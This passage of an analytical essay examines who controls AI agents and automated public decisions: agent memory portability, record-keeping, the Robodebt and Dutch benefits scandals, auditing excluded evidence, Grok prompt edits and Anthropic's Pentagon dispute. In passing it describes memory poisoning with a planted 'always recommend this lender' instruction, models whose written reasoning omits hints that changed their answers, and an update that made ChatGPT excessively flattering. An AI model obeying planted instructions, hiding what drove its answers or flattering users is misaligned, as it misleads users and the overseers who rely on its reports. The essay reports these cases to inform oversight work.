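
Under Doot, a proposal in a white paper, every Indian citizen would own an AI agent. *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure* (Sajjanhar, 2026) describes how it would build on systems India already has, including the biometric identity system Aadhaar, the payment network UPI and DigiLocker, which stores official documents digitally. Ramesh Raskar, a professor at MIT, gives the example of a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar who wants to attend the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. Her agent would remember what she can eat, arrange her travel and lodging, and deal with the sellers' agents.

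Sajjanhar objects that Doot would distribute "mediated access, not infrastructural authority". The woman would have an agent, but other people would still run the identity system, the payment network and the data standards it depends on, and designers would set the agent's goals. If the identity system rejected her fingerprints, her agent could have a perfect record of her needs and still fail to book a train. Sajjanhar also points out that a made-up detail does more damage when an agent acts on it than when a person reads it first.

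This is a strong objection to claims that Doot would decentralise power, but owning one's memory still has value. Lawyers' files help their clients even though lawyers do not own the courts. If the benefits agency's record contains only the employer's version, the care worker needs her own record that the agency cannot edit. How well Doot would provide one is unknown because it is still a proposal.

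Another option is to keep the agent and its memory on a person's own laptop or phone. The provider then can't read the memory unless the software sends it out, and the person won't lose it if the provider changes its business plans. But data stored on a device isn't necessarily private. Von Thun expects agents to collect sensitive data from their users' devices, and quotes Meta's former security chief, who called Muse an "insane" privacy risk.

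The vendor may still control which folders the agent can open, whether the agent can use a rival's model and whether the user can export what it has learned. The vendor could change any of these permissions in an update, much as Google changed what ad blockers could do in Chrome.

A technically confident user could avoid this by running open-source agent software with an open-weight model and refusing updates she dislikes. She would have to handle security fixes and backups herself, and if she lost her laptop without a backup, she would lose the memory too. An encrypted copy on someone else's server would solve that problem, as long as only she held the key. For most people, a library or union that ran the software for its members might be more realistic, although they would have to trust that organization.

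### Moving memory to another provider

Krier disagrees with Kapoor's group about whether people will be able to leave a disloyal agent easily. That depends partly on how much of the agent's memory people can take with them.

Providers offer two main kinds of tool. One lets users download their data, as when ChatGPT users request a file of their past conversations from OpenAI. The other transfers a summary. With Anthropic's import tool for Claude, the user pastes a prompt into her old chatbot to get a written summary of what it has stored about her. She then gives the summary to Claude, which adds it to its memory.

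Summaries are quick and need no cooperation between companies, but they contain only what the old chatbot reports. The chatbot may omit an inferred trait or an old fact that its search failed to find, and the user has no easy way to tell. A provider that wanted to keep its customers could also train its model to answer such requests briefly. A full download is more complete, but the new agent then has to work out what mattered in several years of conversation.

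Jayaram and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the lack of a common standard. Companies can replace one relational database with another fairly easily because nearly all of them use the query language SQL. Agent memory has no equivalent, so each system stores, finds and updates entries in its own way. The researchers also warn that shared memories can carry planted content from one system to another. If a malicious website got "always recommend this lender" into the care worker's old agent, a perfect transfer would copy that instruction too.

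European law helps with some of this. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they provided to a company in a machine-readable format, and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. This right applies when the company processes the data on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them. In their guidance, European regulators treat data collected by observing a person's activity as data the person provided, but they exclude what the company infers from it.

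| What an agent has | Does a chatbot's summary transfer it? | Does Article 20 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences the user stated | Mostly | Yes |
| Messages and files she supplied | Only the gist | Yes |
| Records of what she did | Partly | Generally yes |
| Traits the software inferred | Only if the old chatbot reports them | No |
| Permission to use her bank or email account | No, she has to grant it again | No |

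A separate right of access, in Article 15, can cover traits that a company has inferred about a person. The care worker's European counterpart could therefore learn that her agent had marked her as short of money, but the company would not have to supply the note in a form another agent could use.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, goes further for the largest platforms. They must give users free, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provided or generated, and must let a rival collect it if the user agrees. These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, so the duties could extend to personal agents.

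Neither law offers much help to someone who wants to move her records out of a benefits office. Article 20 does not apply when a public body processes data to carry out its official tasks, and there is no rival office to receive the records. She would have to rely on her rights to access them and have mistakes corrected.

Stanger's comparison with phone numbers is useful partly because it shows why an agent's memory is harder to transfer. A phone number is a short string that means the same thing to every carrier. When someone switches, other networks can look up which carrier now serves the number, and EU rules require the new carrier to activate it within one working day of the agreed date. The customer's call history can stay behind, because the number is useful without it. An agent's memory is useful because of its contents, which two agents may interpret differently. Regulators could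 require companies to transfer the care worker's file quickly, but it would be much harder to require the new agent to interpret it as well as the old one did.

Even a partial transfer would weaken lock-in, judging by the fall from $12.50 to $5 a month. A sensible minimum would cover stated preferences, past dealings and the log of the agent's actions, since those records are the easiest to standardise and the most useful in an appeal.

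### Records that public bodies should keep

Storing as little as possible is a good rule for institutions when someone asks America.gov an embarrassing question, but a bad one when the user is an official. In October 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House preserve its official conversations with chatbots. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*, they were responding to a report that Trump had consulted Grok in December 2025 about how Venezuelans might react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. American forces seized Maduro the following month.

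The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. If nobody kept the conversation, it would be hard to establish even what Trump asked. Raskin and Garcia argue that the questions and answers are presidential records, which belong to the public by law. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves everything the law requires. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives has also told agencies to keep a record of AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions.

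The two Democrats also asked whether the companies behind the chatbots can keep or read what White House staff type. If officials use a commercial service that the government's archiving does not cover, the company may have the only complete copy of what they asked. Deleting the government's copy would then increase the company's power.

Members of the public can also need a record of a conversation. Suppose America.gov gives a pensioner the wrong deadline for joining Medicare, and she misses the real one. By the time she finds out, the site will have discarded its answer. If the site offered visitors a dated, digitally signed copy, she could prove that the answer came from the government, and the government would not have to keep a file on what she asked.

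Scattering memory among citizens also makes repeated mistakes harder to notice. In the office with 500 drafts a day, the slant against people who quit over staffing produces about 4,750 wrong refusals a year. If each person's agent holds only her own records, each may think she was unlucky. A union or legal-aid group could invite them to pool their records. Even if only one in a hundred agreed, the group would have about 48 cases, which should be enough to show that the same mistake keeps happening.

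Those 48 cases would not show how often it happens, because people whose staffing complaints succeeded have little reason to send anything in. Only the agency has a record of everyone who made such a complaint. If it deleted closed files quickly to protect claimants' privacy, it would also delete the best evidence that it had treated them unfairly. It could instead remove the names after the appeal deadline, keep the reasons and outcomes, and publish the refusal rate for each reason.

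## Who can inspect the system and its decisions

If the benefits agency published its refusal rate for each reason for quitting, anyone could see that people who quit over staffing are refused unusually often, but not why. The evidence about staffing might never reach the drafts, the tool might be following an instruction to discount it, or many of the claims might be weak. To find out, somebody has to look at individual cases and the system that prepared them.

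### Inputs, omissions, instructions and reasons

An inspector could look at everything the system received about a case, such as the claim form, the employer's reply and the hearing record, and at anything in the file that the draft left out. The inspector could also look at the system's instructions, including the system prompt and the search settings, and at the explanation in the letter and sometimes a longer one that the model produces on request.

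Contracts and laws differ a lot, but in an agency that rents its drafting tool, access probably looks something like this:

| | Input | Omissions | Instructions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Usually, on appeal | Only by comparing the letter with her own copy | Rarely | What the letter contains |
| Official | Yes, if she opens the file | Only by reading the whole file | Often not | What the draft contains |
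| Auditor | With a legal power to demand it | If the system logged them | If the contract allows | Can test them on many cases |
| Court | In cases that reach it | If one side raises them | Can order disclosure | The written ones |
| Legislature | Seldom for single cases | Almost never | Through an audit or a subpoena | In summary |
| Supplier | Depends on who holds the data | If it keeps the search logs | Its own, and often the agency's | No better than a good auditor |

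The people most likely to notice a fault often cannot trace it. The care worker knows she mentioned staffing, but she cannot see the line about resignations in the system prompt. An engineer at the supplier may be able to read that line but does not know about her night shifts.

Some government offices show people more of the evidence used in decisions about them. In Amsterdam, cars with cameras read number plates and check whether each driver has paid for parking. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how an inspector then looks at four photos for exceptional circumstances, such as unloading, before the city issues a fine. A driver who appeals can see photos of the number plate and the surroundings on a website, and can use them as evidence if, for example, one shows her carrying a sofa. This works well because a parking fine depends on a few facts that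 a camera can record, unlike a decision that depends on why someone left a job.

### Robodebt

Many people could see the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but hardly any of them could stop it. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for benefits it had overpaid. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, explains that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on income averaging. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the scheme took a person's income for a longer period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

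Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. A system that averages her income over the year treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200, the system calculates that she received A$400 too much each fortnight and owes A$5,200. Yet everything she told the department was true. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

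*Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, estimates that Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a press release from a later government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

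Government lawyers identified the problem before the scheme began. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The official inquiry found no evidence that this advice reached Human Services at the time, although Social Services raised the need for a change in the law in early 2015. The people who received the debt notices had no access to this information.

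Some of them complained and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each applied to only one person's debt. The department could have appealed to a higher tier, where a loss would have been public, but it accepted the decisions and kept averaging other people's income.

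Legal-aid lawyers then took the issue to the Federal Court. When they challenged one woman's debt in 2019, the department recalculated it and found she owed nothing, which left the court little to decide. In a second case, the government accepted in November 2019 that the debt had no legal basis, shortly after announcing it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled a class action in 2020, which cost A$1.2 billion according to The New Daily (2023).

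The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then worked out what had happened inside the government. To do so, it issued 380 compulsory notices, heard from 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth. No claimant, and very few courts, could inspect a decision that thoroughly.

Robodebt only partly fits Niu's use of it as an example of harm that builds up out of public view, because the scheme had faced heavy public criticism since the end of 2016, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme points out. Income averaging continued for almost three more years, so people had been raising the alarm for most of the scheme's life. Inspection did not help much until a challenge reached a court that could order the department to stop.

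The commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can check them, and that the government consider a body to audit such systems. It also wanted the tribunal to publish important first-tier decisions. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected a call to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for cabinet documents. BTW Media reports that the official March 2026 update still listed important work on automated decisions and auditing as ongoing. A month later Chaney (2026), an independent MP, complained that there was still no legal framework more than a year after the consultation on it had ended.

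### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 and fell €300 short might have to repay all €10,000. Before October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law.

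A separate system scored applications for risk and helped determine which ones officials checked. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the system had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents did not know they had a score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to look for problems in high-scoring applications without knowing what had raised the scores.

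By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had gone into debt, and some had lost their homes.

Parents appealed, but the courts applied the same strict reading of the law as the tax authority. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for a few hundred families who had used one childminding agency. A legal adviser inside the tax authority reached a similar conclusion in a memo that Parliament did not see until 2020. When parents asked for their files, some received page after page of blacked-out text.

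A lawyer for the parents, two journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents until the story came out. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The committee blamed officials, ministers, judges and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law. Niu cites a similar assessment by the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, which emphasised weak procedural safeguards and the lack of effective remedies.

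Neither scandal involved a language model. The royal commission called Robodebt's automation "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The Dutch system produced a risk score, and officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing rule. Robodebt's income averaging and the Dutch rule were both simple enough for a lawyer to compare quickly with the statute. Publishing Robodebt's instructions would have exposed the averaging, but publishing a drafting tool's instructions would not necessarily expose a slant it picked up in training.

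The failures around the software apply much better to AI intermediaries. Thousands of people could win individual appeals against a drafting tool while it keeps making the same mistake for everyone else. An official who sees a persuasive draft but not the search results behind it is in much the same position as one who sees a risk score without its causes. An agency can still withhold an unwelcome legal opinion, whatever software it uses.

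### Explanation rights and public registers

In the EU, the GDPR already lets a person who is subject to a fully automated decision ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the right might extend to Nevada-style rulings if officials nearly always sign the draft, even though a human makes the final decision.

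The EU AI Act generally treats AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the authority to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The authority must also assign trained people to oversee the system and tell claimants that it is using the system. It has to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the use in an EU database and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

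These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so claimants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

The Act also exempts a system on the high-risk list from the high-risk label if it only prepares for a human assessment, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. The supplier of a tool that summarises claims might argue that it qualifies because the referee still decides, which could matter a great deal to the care worker's European counterpart. If Niu is right that preparing a decision can settle it, the exception covers some of the systems that most need inspection. The supplier would still have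 to document its argument and register the system, so a regulator could disagree.

Even a high-risk system's logs may be deleted before an appeal ends. The average British benefits appeal took 37 weeks in spring 2026. If appeals in an EU country took as long, an agency that kept its logs for only the minimum six months, about 26 weeks, could delete them at least 11 weeks before the average appeal ended.

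Before people can ask for an explanation, they need to know that a system exists. Public registers of algorithms should help, but they have large gaps. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across central government in 2024 and found about 5% in the national register. Many of the 433 were experiments, which partly excuses the agencies. In March 2025 the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that a register that was compulsory for central departments had only 33 entries.

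Even a complete register would be only a starting point, because a typical entry describes a system's purpose and data in general terms and would not include a line about how to treat resignations. The register would mainly help journalists and legal-aid groups, who could use it to make specific requests.

### Prompts, logs and the White House

People can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain officials' chatbot prompts, but only if someone kept them. The British government released seven of Peter Kyle's prompts under such a law. In the United States, FedScoop reports, agencies themselves decide when an official's chatbot use counts as a federal record rather than a personal convenience. An official who thinks of a chatbot as a better search engine may therefore delete a conversation that changed a decision.

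People also have to know which records to ask for. Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI’s Use* (2026), a letter from an American campaign group, requests the Office of Management and Budget's final records on Grok since January 2023. Those records might show how the government assessed the model, but probably not what officials typed into it. Agencies can often withhold internal deliberations and suppliers' trade secrets. A benefits office could also argue that publishing its system prompt would teach people how to word false claims. That worry is reasonable for fraud checks, but it is a weak reason to hide how the office interprets the law.

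The dispute over the president's own chatbot conversations shows how much access depends on the underlying law. In their letter, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) base their claim to the records on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, confirms Raskin and Garcia's request to preserve the chats and adds that they wanted a briefing by 11 November. MeriTalk reports that they also asked how the White House logs and audits its staff's use of chatbots.

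But the administration disputes that the Act binds the president. In April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Act was unconstitutional, and the White House replaced the Act's rules with its own guidance. *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that the guidance covered only emails and text messages, so a conversation with a chatbot would seem to fall outside it. In May a judge ordered most White House staff to follow the Act, but his order does not cover Trump or Vice President Vance (CBS News, *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*). The order might therefore not protect questions that the president types into Grok himself. Appeal judges have since sharply questioned the administration's lawyer about the limits of its position, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions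 Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

In October the two Democrats could ask for records but not compel anyone to produce them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which gives them the power to subpoena. Congress could then also demand logs from the company behind the chatbot, which might be easier than getting them from the president. Whether Congress can inspect the records therefore depends on who won an election and on whether anyone kept the records until then.

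### Inspecting the suppliers

AI companies have recently agreed to more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December they agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

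These measures could seriously reduce dangerous behaviour by the most capable models. One stated aim of the controls is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A benefits tool can meet that aim and still leave the manager's email out of every draft. The accord is also unenforceable, and each company hires its own auditor, who may not want to lose the client. Illinois's law makes audits a legal requirement, which a company cannot drop as easily as a promise. But an audit of the developer still cannot reveal much about a prompt the agency wrote or a search step a contractor added.

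The agency can test each new version of the tool itself if its contract allows. Suppose it keeps 200 old staffing claims that experienced referees decided after reading everything, and runs them through each version. If the old version recommends refusing 80 and the new one 110, the agency knows the tool's recommendations have changed before any claimant gets a letter. It can do this without seeing the model's weights, but it needs to keep the test claims from the supplier, which could otherwise tune the tool to do well on them.

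### Logs and a model's reasons

Some researchers expect automation to make government more open. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), in a submission to the Robodebt inquiry, blamed the scandal on poor design and argued that good automated systems can make decisions faster and more transparent. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that a human decision-maker can hide a prejudice, even from herself, while anyone with access to an algorithm can test it for discrimination by changing one fact about a person and seeing whether the result changes.

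An auditor can rerun a drafting tool on the same case, which is an advantage over human referees, who cannot forget a case and decide it again without the manager's email. The auditor can run the file 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If the tool recommends refusal 30 times with the email and 80 times without, the email matters a lot. If the figures are 80 and 81, the email has almost no effect, even if the tool's letter discusses it respectfully.

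Asking the model for its reasons is much less reliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a complete log of a model's written reasoning can omit what determined the answer.

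People are not very reliable at explaining their own decisions either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. A referee's explanation of her ruling might be no more accurate than a model's.

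How much this matters depends on how the reasons will be used. Alfrink and colleagues draw on a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a system reached a result, and a justification, which defends the result by an outside standard such as the law. At her hearing, the care worker mostly needs a justification. If the letter says she never told her manager about the staffing, she can produce the email and win, even if that claim had nothing to do with the model's output.

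But justifications can hide a pattern. Suppose the tool refuses most staffing claims and gives a different acceptable reason each time, such as a missing date or a late complaint. Each refusal might survive an appeal. Only someone who can compare many cases, or rerun them with one fact changed, would discover that the refusals had staffing in common.

Logs therefore make an agency more open mainly to people who can run such tests, and those people need the exact version of the model that wrote the drafts. If the supplier has retired that version, an auditor has only the written reasons. An agency that runs an open-weight model, as Colorado did, can keep a copy for as long as appeals are possible.

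### Auditing omitted documents

Niu proposes a right to audit "negative provenance", which means being able to check the material that a system passed over as well as the sources it cites. For each important output, the system would attach an evidence bundle that separates three kinds of material:

1. documents that the model received
2. documents that the search found but then excluded
3. passages that the software cut because the text was too long

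An excluded document would come with a few details, such as its date and relevance score, and a standard code for why the system left it out. The codes could include "redundant", "too old" or "wrong jurisdiction". The agency would also keep the query, the version of the document collection and the cut-off scores, so that an auditor could reconstruct the search. Niu suggests a similar record for welfare systems, showing which data about a person the software used, ignored or gave less weight. None of this requires access to the inside of the model.

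For the care worker's forty-document file, a list of the thirty documents that the tool excluded would start with the manager's email, which scored just below the cut-off. Adding this list should take little extra work, because the software has already calculated the scores and only has to save them.

Reading the lists is harder, because an office with 500 drafts a day and thirty exclusions in each would produce 15,000 entries daily. Officials who lack time to check the drafts will not check the entries either. Niu's better idea is to look for patterns, which an auditor can do without reading every entry. If an auditor samples 300 staffing claims and finds that the tool excluded 45% of the emails from managers but only 5% of the employers' formal statements, the search step probably favours employers.

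The bundle would also fail to show some of the documents the tool left out. Many search systems first pick out a group of candidates and then rank them more carefully. If the first step picks twenty documents and the email comes twenty-fifth, the email would not be on the list of exclusions because it never became a candidate. For a single claim, the agency could solve this by listing every document in the file. It could not do so for a database of a million rulings, so an auditor would have to run her own searches to see what the tool failed to find.

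A bigger gap is that a model can receive a document and then leave its contents out of the draft. If the care worker's remark was on the claim form, which any sensible search would include, Niu's bundle would correctly record that the model received the form, even though the letter omitted the remark. This problem should grow as agencies adopt models that can take in a whole file at once, because fewer omissions will then happen during the search. An auditor would have to rerun drafts with and without particular evidence, or compare the drafts with the files by hand, to catch omissions made during drafting.

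The audit therefore seems worth the cost of requiring it, but it would work best alongside such tests and would be more useful if claimants also got the list. Niu writes mainly about reviewers inside or above the institution, who see thousands of files and know none of the people in them. The care worker already knows which email to look for and could read forty titles in a couple of minutes.

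## Who can change the rules

Suppose the care worker finds her manager's email on a list of documents the tool excluded, and an auditor finds that the tool excludes such emails in most staffing cases. Neither of them can change the search settings, so the wrong refusals will continue until somebody else does.

### Seven ways to change a drafting tool

Seven kinds of change could alter how a drafting tool treats people who quit over staffing. Contracts differ, but at an agency that rents its tool, control over these changes probably looks something like this:

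| What changes | Who can change it | How fast it acts | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer | Weeks or months to prepare, then at once for everyone on the new version | Customers learn that a new version exists, but seldom how it treats their cases |
| The developer's published principles | The developer | Only once it trains a model on them | Anyone who reads them |
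| The system prompt | The agency or the supplier | Minutes | Usually only the people who edit it |
| The retrieval index (the documents the tool can search) | The agency or a contractor | Minutes to days | Almost nobody |
| Tool permissions | The agency, the supplier and whoever writes the connection standard | Minutes for a setting, months for a standard | Users, if something stops working |
| Terms of use | The developer, or both sides if they negotiated a contract | On the date in the notice or contract | Customers, but not claimants |
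| Withdrawal of the model | The developer or the cloud provider | At once, or after months of notice | Customers, usually in advance |

The fastest-acting changes are mostly the ones that the fewest people hear about. A union might learn of a memo telling referees to be stricter about resignations, but a line can be added to the system prompt without even the referees knowing.

Under American law, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments before it adopts a new binding rule, but it can generally explain how it reads an existing rule without doing so. The agency could argue that its line about resignations only explains what "good reason" means. That argument would be weaker if referees signed nearly every draft, because the line would then bind them in practice.

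Control over the prompt also gives less power if somebody else can replace the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began to withdraw the update within days. That August the company removed several older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored one for paying users after they complained. Those users had some influence because they could cancel their subscriptions. Benefit claimants are not the supplier's customers, so they would have to persuade the agency to complain for them.

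### The edits to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs a version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 the bot began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said somebody had edited the bot's system prompt early on the 14th to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The company called the edit unauthorised but did not name the person responsible.

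Something similar had happened in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the line.

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It also said employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review and that staff would monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

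Publishing Grok's prompt helped outsiders, but only to a limited extent. In early July they could read a new instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the bot praised Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. Four days later, in a fuller explanation, xAI blamed different instructions, which an update to separate code had reactivated for about 16 hours. If that is right, someone who studied only the published prompt could have missed the main cause. The company said it had removed the old code and would publish the new prompt.

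The same month, users noticed that a new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model's reasoning had led it to search for what the company or Musk might have said. Apparently nobody had instructed it to do this, so even a complete and accurate copy of the prompt would not have revealed the behavior.

In May, one edit reached everyone who asked the bot a question, and people caught it quickly because the answers were absurd. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer, and so could the line about resignations.

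Grok is also one of the two models behind America.gov. Editing the prompt of the bot on X would presumably not affect the government's site, which needs its own instructions, but a change in Grok's training could affect both.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about terms of use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic would not agree to two of them, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters, reports that in February 2026 the company rejected Defence Secretary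 Pete Hegseth's demand to drop these limits.

Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March. The designation keeps Claude out of the department's own contracts and other contractors' work for the department. The decision relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal judge in San Francisco found that the designation under one law was invalid and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

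Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the majority's reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority found this fear reasonable. The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law required such intent.

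On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

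The Pentagon's supporters can describe this as a private company overruling an elected government. A limit that goes beyond the law forbids something the law allows, and voters never chose Anthropic to set such limits. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a television interview of 20 November in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes wider limits than the two Anthropic insisted on. He says the terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If so, an officer planning an operation would have to consider how a company might interpret its own contract.

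Others can describe the same events as a supplier checking state power. Surveillance may be lawful only because the legislature never imagined that software could read everyone's messages. As armies and agencies replace people who could refuse an order, suppliers may be among the few left who can refuse. The Pentagon also did more than take its business elsewhere, because it restricted what other companies may use. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, who served under both parties, told the court that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. They warned that developers will stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

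Which description fits better depends partly on how easily the government can switch to another supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the department expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October, about seven months after the designation. Anthropic could therefore make the Pentagon's work harder for a while, but could not permanently stop it from doing anything. The military even used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker.

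The company would have much more power if every good supplier imposed the same limits, because the limits would then work like a law that no legislature had passed. There is some sign of this in OpenAI's own Pentagon contracts, which OpenAI says rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But OpenAI also says companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

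The ruling could matter to ordinary agencies because its reasoning applies to nearly every company that rents out a closed model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If being able to update a model makes its supplier a risk, governments have a strong reason to run open-weight models themselves, although someone else will have trained those models too.

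### Values that come with the model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a government buying a frontier model also takes on its developer's values. They object to this even in the developer's own country, because a company and a department privately settle important questions that a legislature should have a say in. They add that better safety training would not solve the problem, because it arises even when the model behaves exactly as its developer intended.

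The Pentagon is an unusual buyer because it knew about the limits, had lawyers to contest them, and could find other suppliers. The argument seems stronger for a benefits agency that never examines its model's defaults, though the choices there are much less dramatic.

Developers do not fully control these choices either. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the evaluation firm Vals AI asked models to mark military targets in images. On satellite photographs, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses, while the newer Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Yet Anthropic's rules of October 2026 forbid customers from building targeting software with Claude.

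The researchers link the increase to the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which they say no longer emphasises peacefulness. This explanation is uncertain because developers change many other things between models. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards. If the company did not want this behaviour, elected officials lost control over a choice about values, but the company did not deliberately make that choice either.

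### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. He said ministries would gradually hand it decisions on tenders, and that this would make tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website for public services.

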